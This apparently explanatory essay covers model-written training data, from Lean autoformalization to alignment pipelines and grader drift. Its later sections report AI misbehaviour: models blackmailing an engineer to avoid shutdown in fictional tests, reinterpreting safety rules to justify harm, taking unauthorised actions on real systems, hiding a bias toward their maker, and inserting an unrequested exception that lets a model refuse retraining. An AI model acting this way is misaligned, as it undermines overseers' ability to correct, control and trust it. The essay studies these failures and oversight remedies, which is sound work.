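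Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied the idea on a far larger scale. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model turned about one million problems into some 80 million formal statements. The system tried to prove or disprove each one and learned from the attempts that Lean confirmed. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems. It kept improving even though people hadn't written most of its training data, because the improvement required computation but no new information about the world. This kind of checking can't restore Merin's address, which doesn't follow from any axioms.

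Lean guarantees that a theorem follows from the definitions and axioms. As the university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* points out, it can't guarantee that the formal statement means what the mathematician meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a model defined "prime" to cover 2 and every odd number above 1, the statement would be easy to prove, since 4 is 2 + 2 and any larger even number is 3 plus an odd number above 1. Lean would accept the proof, even though it would be about a set that includes non-primes such as 9 and 15.

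The description theory handles "Peano" badly, but it is nearly right for a symbol in Lean. The symbol's definition determines what it applies to, whatever its name suggests, so a mistake in the definition changes what the symbol refers to. When the model then writes in English that it has proved something about primes, the word "primes" presumably still refers to primes, so the proof doesn't fully support the English sentence.

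Mistranslation may not matter for training a prover, since, as Hubert and colleagues note, a mistranslated problem is still a valid formal problem and so still useful practice. It matters a great deal if a later model learns from the pair of English and formal statements, or if someone relies on the result. In tests reported in *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026), checking that a formal statement was well formed caught 41 percent of those whose meaning had drifted, and asking a language model caught 63 percent. The paper's own method, which compares what each statement implies and what implies it, caught 90 percent and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the good ones. But it also uses a model to translate the test statements into Lean, so a misunderstanding that affects both translations could go undetected. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and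 colleagues, 2026) breaks the comparison down phrase by phrase and still finds it difficult to automate. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote in a Lean discussion in December 2025 that he had always pushed back against trusting AI to formalise definitions. Definitions seem the right place for human attention, because they are short and everything after them depends on them.

### Who keeps finding things out

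People still have to go and look to learn most facts about the world. Le asks why anyone would keep doing so once an AI model can give the answer. In his formal model, a right answer is worth 1. People can find out for themselves at a cost c and always be right, or ask the AI model for free and be right with probability a. They then write down what they believe, and the next AI model trains on it.

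Finding out is worth 1 − c and asking is worth a. While the model is more accurate than 1 − c, more people ask and fewer look, so the training text fills with copies and accuracy falls. If accuracy drops below 1 − c, people go back to looking. The two balance at

a = 1 − c.

If finding out costs 0.3, the model ends up right 70 percent of the time, and people are on average no better off than before it existed. For facts that cost 0.8 to find out, it would be right only 20 percent of the time. If facts change at rate u and text copies perfectly, the share of training text that has to be fresh is

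f = u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u)),

or about 12 percent when u is 0.05 and c is 0.3. Text that models publish directly raises the burden on people. If it makes up 60 percent of the total, about 31 percent of people have to find things out for themselves, instead of 12 percent.

The most pessimistic result depends on everyone facing the same cost of finding out. When Le let costs vary evenly between 0 and 0.6, with 30 percent of text coming directly from models, accuracy settled at 81 percent and the average payoff at 0.84, compared with 0.70 without a model. People with the highest costs gained the most. Checking answers also helps, as long as it costs less than c(1 − c), or 0.21 here. If checking costs 0.05 and people look further only when an answer is wrong, accuracy and the average payoff both settle at about 0.93.

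Le has not tested any of this on real users, and there are reasons to expect them to differ. A highway office publishes road closures whether or not drivers ask a chatbot, because that is its job. People may also misjudge how accurate a chatbot is and keep asking it questions long after that stops being worthwhile. Still, the supply of fresh data may shrink because the chatbots are good, and Le's model includes this possibility, which studies of recursive training usually leave out.

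### Which remedies ground a name again

On Devitt's view, which the earlier example of Ida Maren applied, a name's reference depends on its use by people in contact with its bearer. A clerk who sees the closed barrier and writes "the Penny Bridge is closed" grounds the name again. So does a user who walks to the bridge to check a model's answer and reports what she found. A verifier who stands on the boardwalk and confirms a sentence about Heron Loop probably does too, if accepting the sentence counts as using the name.

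Old human text records earlier groundings but adds no new ones. Likelihood filters and detectors add none either, because they examine only text. A rewritten notice can pass on the name that the clerk grounded, but five versions of it still contain only one grounding. A verifier that compares sentences with an atlas can correct a model about Paris, but it doesn't add to the groundings of "Paris", because the atlas's makers also got the name from others. The proof checker Lean is harder to classify. Nobody perceives a prime number, so an account based on contact with objects needs a supplement before it applies to mathematical words.

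An instrument can supply information about a thing without grounding a name in it. A sensor on the Penny Bridge may supply fresh data on every opening and closing, and a model trained on that data could track the bridge very well. But the sensor has no thought about the bridge for its label to express. On Michaelson's account of Devitt, whatever grounding there is comes from the engineer who installed the sensor and entered the bridge's name. If she entered the name of the footbridge by mistake, years of accurate readings would not correct it.

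## Model-written data in alignment training

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, for example by being honest and avoiding harm. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how, when developers first trained models on human ratings, only people could write good enough answers or give reliable ratings, but this soon changed. Models now write much of the data that teaches other models which answers count as "harmful" or "honest", and these labels are harder to check than the name of a city.

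Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced an early version of alignment training on model-written data, called Constitutional AI, in 2022. TDWI (2026), a data-education organisation, describes two phases. In the first, a model criticised and revised its own answers using written principles, then was trained on the revisions. In the second, a model compared pairs of answers, and its preferences replaced human ratings. The programmer Willison (2024) wrote that a later variant, which Anthropic used to shape Claude's character, "effectively results in the model training itself".

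### One round of a pipeline

Claude's current constitution is a document that explains the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. According to Anthropic, Claude uses it to produce conversations, answers and rankings of possible answers, all of which Anthropic can use to train future versions of Claude.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe one such pipeline in detail. They were trying to stop a kind of misbehaviour that had turned up in fictional tests, where a model working for a company might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three tests of this sort, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time. The most efficient remedy they found was a set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. They made it in six steps:

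1. Claude reads the constitution and a short summary of the unwanted behaviour, and lists the principles that seem relevant.
2. For each principle, Claude invents types of request, then particular scenarios, then the user's message.
3. Claude tries out the messages and rewrites them to be more realistic.
4. Claude drafts an answer, with part of the constitution added to its instructions.
5. A new instance of Claude compares the answer with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites it.
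6. The researchers fine-tune a model on the finished conversations.

In one of these conversations, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure. It says the grid's operations teams, executives and perhaps regulators should decide, and goes through what they should consider.

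People made the decisions at the start and end of the process. They wrote the constitution, though Anthropic also asked earlier Claude models for comments. They chose which behaviour to work on and wrote the instructions for each step. In one instruction, they complained that Claude's simulated users were too well organised and kept introducing themselves by name. They had Sonnet 4 write the data because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour. Then they compared versions of the dataset by test results. The published steps don't include a person approving each conversation.

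Step 5 mattered most. Without it, the trained model misbehaved 19 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for the full pipeline. Step 4 had already given the model part of the constitution, so the gain came from reviewing a finished answer with the text available, not just from having the text.

A similar pipeline produces documents about the constitution. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divides them into several thousand subtypes. It writes the documents, a new instance revises them, and the pipeline keeps those that score well enough for consistency with the constitution. The instructions sensibly forbid invented facts about the outside world and invented experts (names like H. Lindqvist that refer to nobody), since a model might learn these as true.

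Each step uses the best model available at the time, so a model that trained on one round's data may write the next round's.

### What "harm" and "honest" refer to

The constitution is written in ordinary English, so if a model can borrow the reference of "Peano" from human writing, it can presumably borrow that of "honest" too. Suppose a grader, a model that scores other models' answers, has learned that honest people often admit uncertainty, and begins to score any answer with a caveat as honest. A successor trained on these scores may label a false statement honest as long as it begins with "I may be wrong". On Kripke's picture, the successor's word still refers to honesty, and the successor is mistaken about which answers are honest.

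This shouldn't reassure the developers much, because they want the model to *be* honest, and that depends on what its internal states respond to. Training selected those states for matching the grader's scores, so on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account they may have the function of detecting caveats. Even if that account is wrong, the states still track caveats, and the model will behave accordingly.

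Whether a grader can be wrong about honesty depends on whether its developers defer to people or to the grader about what "honest" means. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could defer to experts who could. A model grader, however, learned to judge honesty from people's writing and ratings. If people reject one of its verdicts and the developers retrain it, the developers are treating human usage as the standard. If they keep the verdict and dismiss people's disagreement as noise, "honest" in their reports has become a technical term, defined as whatever the grader scores highly. The grader can't be wrong about honesty in that sense, but readers who take the word in its usual sense will be misled.

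Anthropic treats the letter and spirit of the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave. This ranks a human text above any grader, but in the pipeline Claude is usually the one applying that text, and a model can apply it badly. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on synthetic documents about a "spec", a description of intended behaviour, before fine-tuning them on examples. When the spec contained only rules, models sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. In one Qwen model, the rate of such reasoning was 20 percent. It fell to 12 percent when the researchers added more detailed rules, and to 2 percent when they instead explained the reasons for the original rules.

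Another of their experiments shows that the same examples can lead models to different values. They first trained one copy of a Llama model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, by a liking for affordable things. They trained a second copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same statements of those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American positions in politics. A person could have reviewed and approved every cheese example without being able to tell which of the two values the model would learn.

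Value words raise a further difficulty. The chemistry of water determines what counts as water even if nobody knows any chemistry, but philosophers disagree about whether anything does the same for "harm". If facts about harm don't depend on anyone's opinion, people and graders could all be wrong, and agreement with people is only evidence that a grader is accurate. If people's shared practice determines what counts as harm, agreement with people is closer to accuracy itself. But that practice could change if people read millions of model-written answers and gradually adopted the models' narrower use of "harm". The word might then come to refer to something narrower, much as "Madagascar" came to refer to the island, and a later comparison would find that people and graders agree perfectly.

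### Mistakes without an atlas

Developers can check a city's latitude against an atlas and a formal proof with a proof checker such as Lean, but to check a verdict that a piece of advice was harmless, they usually need another judgement from a person or a model. If the second judge makes the same mistake as the first, the error goes undetected.

Kutasov and colleagues ran into something like this in an early attempt, when they had Claude generate conversations that resembled the blackmail tests and used a model as a judge to keep about 10,000 in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22 to 15 percent. Selecting conversations with the preference model, which scored answers in Anthropic's ordinary training, worked even less well. They think this model, like Claude at the time, was a poor judge of how to behave in such situations. This would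 be expected from Yi and colleagues' result about verifiers, since a model that learns from filtered data moves towards the judgments of the person or model behind the filter.

Some questions about behaviour have checkable answers, such as whether an e-mail contained a threat or whether a model altered a log. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) relied on such answers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, and measured the results with public benchmarks. Claude's best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose failures they could measure partly because an automated researcher's errors may go unnoticed where fallible human judgement is the only check. Benchmarks still depend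 on judgement, however, because somebody had to decide beforehand which answers would count as deceptive.

People also disagree with one another about harm, so when a person and a grader differ, most other people may disagree with that person too. A grader that reads only text may miss how the model reached its answer. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

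### How far a grader can drift

Suppose a grader agrees with people on 90 percent of yes-or-no cases, such as whether a reply would cause harm. Developers train a successor on its verdicts, then train another on the successor's, and each agrees with its predecessor on 95 percent of cases. (Both figures are invented.) Let a be the share of cases on which the current grader agrees with people. If a successor is equally likely to depart from right and wrong verdicts, it will agree with people when it copies a right verdict or reverses a wrong one. Its share is therefore

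0.95a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.05 + 0.9a.

Starting from 0.9, agreement with people after t copies is

0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9ᵗ.

The figure is 86 percent after one copy and 74 percent after five, and it keeps falling towards 50 percent, which is chance. Developers who compared each grader only with the one before it would find 95 percent agreement every time and could miss the decline.

The result changes a lot if the errors aren't independent. Suppose the first grader's mistakes were spread evenly over all cases, but the copying errors all fall in the same difficult tenth, where every successor in effect tosses a coin. Successors still agree with their predecessors 95 percent of the time, but agreement with people drops to 86 percent at the first copy and stays there. At the other extreme, every copying error might change a verdict that matched people's, perhaps because each generation is a little more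 lenient than the last towards answers in its own style. Agreement with people then falls by five points with every copy.

| Copies | Independent errors | Errors in the same tenth of cases | Every error overturns a right verdict | Independent errors, people relabel a tenth each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 86% | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| 2 | 82% | 86% | 80% | 85% |
| 5 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 81% |
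| 10 | 64% | 86% | 40% | 78% |

In the last column, people label a random tenth of the cases each round, and the successor learns those answers exactly. Agreement then levels off at about 76 percent. To keep it at 90 percent, people would have to label about 29 percent of the cases each round. Real graders should need fewer labels, because a model can apply what it learns from one case to similar ones.

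### Whether the training carries over

The best evidence for model-written data comes from the advice conversations. Claude wrote all the questions and answers, about three million tokens, and training on them cut misbehaviour in the tests from 22 to about 1 percent. The tests differ greatly from the conversations, where a user has the dilemma, because in the tests the model faces it and can act on it. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from conversations that imitated the tests, but they needed about 85 million tokens, and that training didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The advice conversations produced the best overall score on a broader automated assessment.

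Documents about the constitution, mixed with stories of AIs behaving well, lowered the blackmail rate in another experiment from 65 to 19 percent. Models wrote these too, apart from passages quoted from the constitution. So nearly all the text that taught the new behaviour was model-written, although people had written the principles behind it. (After the documents, the model also trained on general chat transcripts from Anthropic's usual mix.)

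These results show that values can carry over from model-written data to new situations, at least after a single round of training. They don't cover many rounds, where each model learns from data written by the previous one. Kutasov and colleagues also didn't test advice conversations written by people, which might have worked better or worse.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, compares two copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 340 million tokens of synthetic documents in which AIs behave well, and the other on documents in which they behave badly. Both then had further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. Neither did consistently better in more realistic chats or in tasks where the model acted as an agent, and on one benchmark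 the second copy did better.

Part of the explanation may be the training that followed the documents. Li and colleagues lowered misbehaviour in a Qwen model from 68 to 5 percent by combining documents with examples of good behaviour, and neither the documents nor the examples came close to that alone. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so its models weren't trained on such examples. Anthropic's gains did persist through later reinforcement learning, but Anthropic had chosen tasks targeting harmlessness for that stage. Long training on mathematics and code may be a harder test of whether the gains last.

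In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses failures outside fictional tests, in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security testing. Anthropic blames poor operational security, but also motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

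Lindsey's remark and the results of Kutasov and colleagues can both be true, since a method may work on every test its developers thought of and still fail elsewhere. This evidence also doesn't identify model-written data as the cause. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude 4's misbehaviour largely to the fact that nearly all its safety training consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools, a gap that human writers could also have left.

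### Keeping people in the chain

The drift calculation is a good reason to compare every new grader with people as well as with its predecessor. Developers can do this with an anchor set, a collection of human-labelled cases that is never used in training. If developers train on cases that imitate the anchor set, scores on it may improve while behaviour elsewhere doesn't, as happened when Kutasov and colleagues imitated the blackmail tests. The set also has to be large. With 100 cases, chance typically moves a score near 90 percent by about three points, so a fall to 86 percent would be easy to miss. With 1,000 cases, chance moves it by about one point. Old labels are worth keeping, with their dates, in case models change how people use the word "harm".

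A grader from a different lineage can expose errors that a model shares with its relatives. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work on research tasks at Epoch AI, a research group. If graders of ethical answers have the same habit, a filter that relies on them will throw out some of the human writing that a lineage most needs. A grader may also favour the company that made it, which another company's model has no obvious reason to do. In an interview with Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans described asking Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI, and it didn't disclose the bias.

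How much a second grader helps depends on how many errors the two share. If each agrees with people on 90 percent of cases and their errors are independent, they will disagree with each other on 18 percent. People who review only those cases will find 90 percent of the first grader's mistakes. If the graders share half their mistakes, they will disagree on only 10 percent of cases, and people will find only half of the first grader's mistakes. The second scenario may be more realistic, since most large models learn from largely the same web pages.

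Alemohammad and colleagues found that small models gained most from training on their own text and least from training on another family's. This is a weak reason to have a model's own lineage write its training data even if other lineages grade it, because the models in the study trained on unprompted text, not ethical advice.

Tests should include many cases on which people and the grader disagree. When they agree, a good answer can't show whether the new model has learned the people's standard or the grader's. If they agree 90 percent of the time, only one case in ten on an ordinary test can distinguish the two. If the model matches the grader's judgments on most of the disputed cases, it has probably learned the grader's standard. Selecting only cases where the grader is uncertain could miss some disagreements. Luo and colleagues, who use a similar method to choose mathematics and science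 problems for training, point out that a model whose answers all agree may be confidently wrong. Some of the cases that people label should therefore be chosen at random.

Developers also need records of where their data came from. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help write documents that would make a model more willing to accept correction, even in extreme cases. In tests, the trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many of the documents it had seen. When he pressed Claude for a reason, it said it had added an exception he hadn't asked for, which let a model refuse to make a change itself if it found the change abhorrent. Claude dated the addition to 27 November, but the notes contained no reason for it. This is one person's anecdote, and it relies partly on Claude's explanation of its own conduct. But the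 cheese experiment shows that background documents can determine which value a model takes from its examples, so an exception like this could matter even if every example looked right.

A useful record would list which model wrote each document, what instructions the model followed, and any later changes and who made them. Reading the documents can't replace this record, because in subliminal learning a teacher model's trait passes to a student model through text that never mentions the trait. If developers discover a fault in a model that has been writing their training data, they will need the records to find and remove what it wrote.
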